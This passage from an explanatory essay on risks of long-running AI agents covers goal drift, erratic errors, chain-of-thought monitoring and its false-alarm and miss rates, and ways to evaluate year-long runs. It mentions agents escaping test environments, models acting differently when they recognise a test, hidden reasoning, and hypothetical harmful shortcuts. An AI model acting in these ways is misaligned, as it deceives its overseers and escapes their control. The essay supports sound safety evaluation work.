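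In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. He also points out that a model with very little variance would count as highly incoherent if its bias were even smaller, and that this would be no reason to think it harmless. One of the researchers agreed with some of this and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. Hägele and colleagues call the link between length and erratic errors their most robust finding.

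High error-incoherence doesn't rule out consistent behavior within a long run. Suppose ten runs of an agent each settle on a different harmful shortcut and pursue it persistently for a week. Error-incoherence is high because the errors vary greatly between runs, but within each run the agent is as single-minded as the AI in classic accounts of misalignment. The study didn't measure consistency within a run, and its software agents had at most 250 messages and one hour per task.

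### Drift over longer tasks

The simplest argument that longer runs go wrong more often is that each step carries a small risk. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of making a serious mistake at each step, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10% over 1,000 steps and 63% over 10,000. Real agents don't follow this calculation closely, because they correct some mistakes and one mistake can make the next more likely.

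*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it gets stuck in a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovers. These breakdowns show no clear link to the context window filling up, so a larger memory might not prevent them. A model's average profit would not reveal them.

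Conduct can also improve over time. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes agents that traded with one another for a simulated year. The odds of a misaligned message fell by about 10% every 30 simulated days, although earlier work on people and on AI agents had suggested that such messages would become more common. At that pace, the odds after a year would be roughly a quarter of what they were at the start, so a rate of 10% would fall to about 3%. One possible reason is that the worst-behaved agents went bankrupt, but individual agents also improved, so bankruptcies can't explain the whole decline. The agents may have tested their trading partners early on and then settled into a routine.

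Good results on single questions are a poor predictor of how a model behaves over a long task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did extremely well on single-turn benchmarks, yet many drifted from their goals under pressure from the text in their context. It warns that when several agents share a long task, one may inherit another's drift. Very long runs seem especially vulnerable to this, because the model starts each new stretch from summaries and notes written during an earlier one.

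Two possible remedies are to split a long objective into smaller tasks that are easier to check, and to train agents to reassess regularly whether they are still pursuing the objective. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the literature it cites contains no benchmark that measures whether either method keeps agents on their objective over hours or days.

### Reading a long chain of thought

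Longer reasoning is attractive for safety because it leaves more text to inspect. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI had an AI monitor predict facts about another model's behaviour from its chain of thought, and found that longer chains were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model reasoning for longer could also match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, though it used more computing overall.

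A likely reason is that a model with little room to write has to do more of its work inside the network, where a monitor that reads text can't follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates two things a monitor needs. Legibility means a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage means the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. They found that several leading models did well on both. Their method measures how models write by default, so it can't show how well a monitor would work on a model that deliberately hid its reasoning.

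Using more compute at inference doesn't always make the written reasoning more faithful to how the model reached its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) sampled several answers to each problem in parallel rather than extending the reasoning. Faithfulness rose sharply for Claude Opus 4.5 but didn't change significantly for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

Outsiders often can't read a model's chain of thought, in which case a longer one doesn't help them audit the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave users only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic offered fuller access for some models but left the reasoning out by default for Fable and Mythos.

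Length also makes monitoring harder. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 2,500 hours to read a run of 50 million tokens, so software has to do most of the reading. If a monitor wrongly flags one in every 1,000 passages of 10,000 tokens, it raises about five false alarms in that run. On the 130 billion tokens of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search, it would raise about 13,000.

A monitor has to improve as runs get longer just to keep the risk constant. The agent with a one in 10,000 chance of a slip at each step might have a monitor that catches 90% of slips in time. Over 10,000 steps, the chance that at least one slip gets past the monitor is about 10%. Over 100,000 steps it is 63%, and the monitor would have to catch 99% of slips to bring it back to 10%. Guan and colleagues' result suggests that longer reasoning helps monitors somewhat, but nobody has shown that this help grows fast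 enough to offset the added steps over days or weeks.

### Testing an agent that will run for a year

Some behaviors might appear only after a model has run for months. As with ability, the only sure way to test for them is to run the model for the full length of time. At the pace of releases Brown described to No Priors, four to six newer models would come out during a year-long test. The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* reports that Brown told a conference panel in July 2026 that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it.

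Running many copies of an agent at once can replace longer runs only if the risk stays constant as the agent keeps running, a strong assumption that only longer runs can test. When n independent runs show no serious incident, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 300 year-long runs without an incident, the rate is probably below 1% per year. Running 3,600 agents for one month also gives 300 agent-years, and it gives the same assurance if the monthly risk stays constant over the year. But if the monthly risk grows in proportion to the time an agent has been running, the average month of a year is 6.5 times as risky as the first, and the one-month test understates the risk by that factor.

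Long tests carry risks of their own, since in several incidents in 2026 AI agents left the environments in which companies were testing them.

Evaluators can shorten the wait by simulating time, as the trading experiment did. However, a simulation contains only the events its designers thought of, and a model that recognizes it as a test may behave differently in real use. A trend fitted to short runs may predict gradual changes, such as a shift in the share of misaligned messages, but not sudden breakdowns like those in Vending-Bench. *Emergence World* (2026) ran simulated societies of ten agents several times each and found that, although the numbers varied, each society behaved in broadly the same way every time. If that holds elsewhere, a few complete long runs could show how events typically unfold, though probably not the rare disasters.

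A company could also release a model in stages, with few users and short runs at first. Suppose it allows runs of one day and doubles the limit whenever a run at the current limit ends without trouble. It would permit the first 256-day run after 255 days, and by then about three or four newer models would be out. Evidence about the old model would still be somewhat informative about its successors if their training was similar, but a change in training could change how they behave in the eleventh month of a run.

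Watching agents in use avoids the delay and covers the conditions that matter. But it finds problems only as they happen, so it works best where someone can stop the agent and undo the damage. Undoing the damage may be impossible within seconds of an agent deleting a backup or leaking a file.

The most cautious option is to let no agent run longer than its developers have tested. If their tests lasted a week, the operator would stop each agent after a week and start a new one. The new agent would need the old agent's notes to continue the work, and any drift in those notes could carry over.
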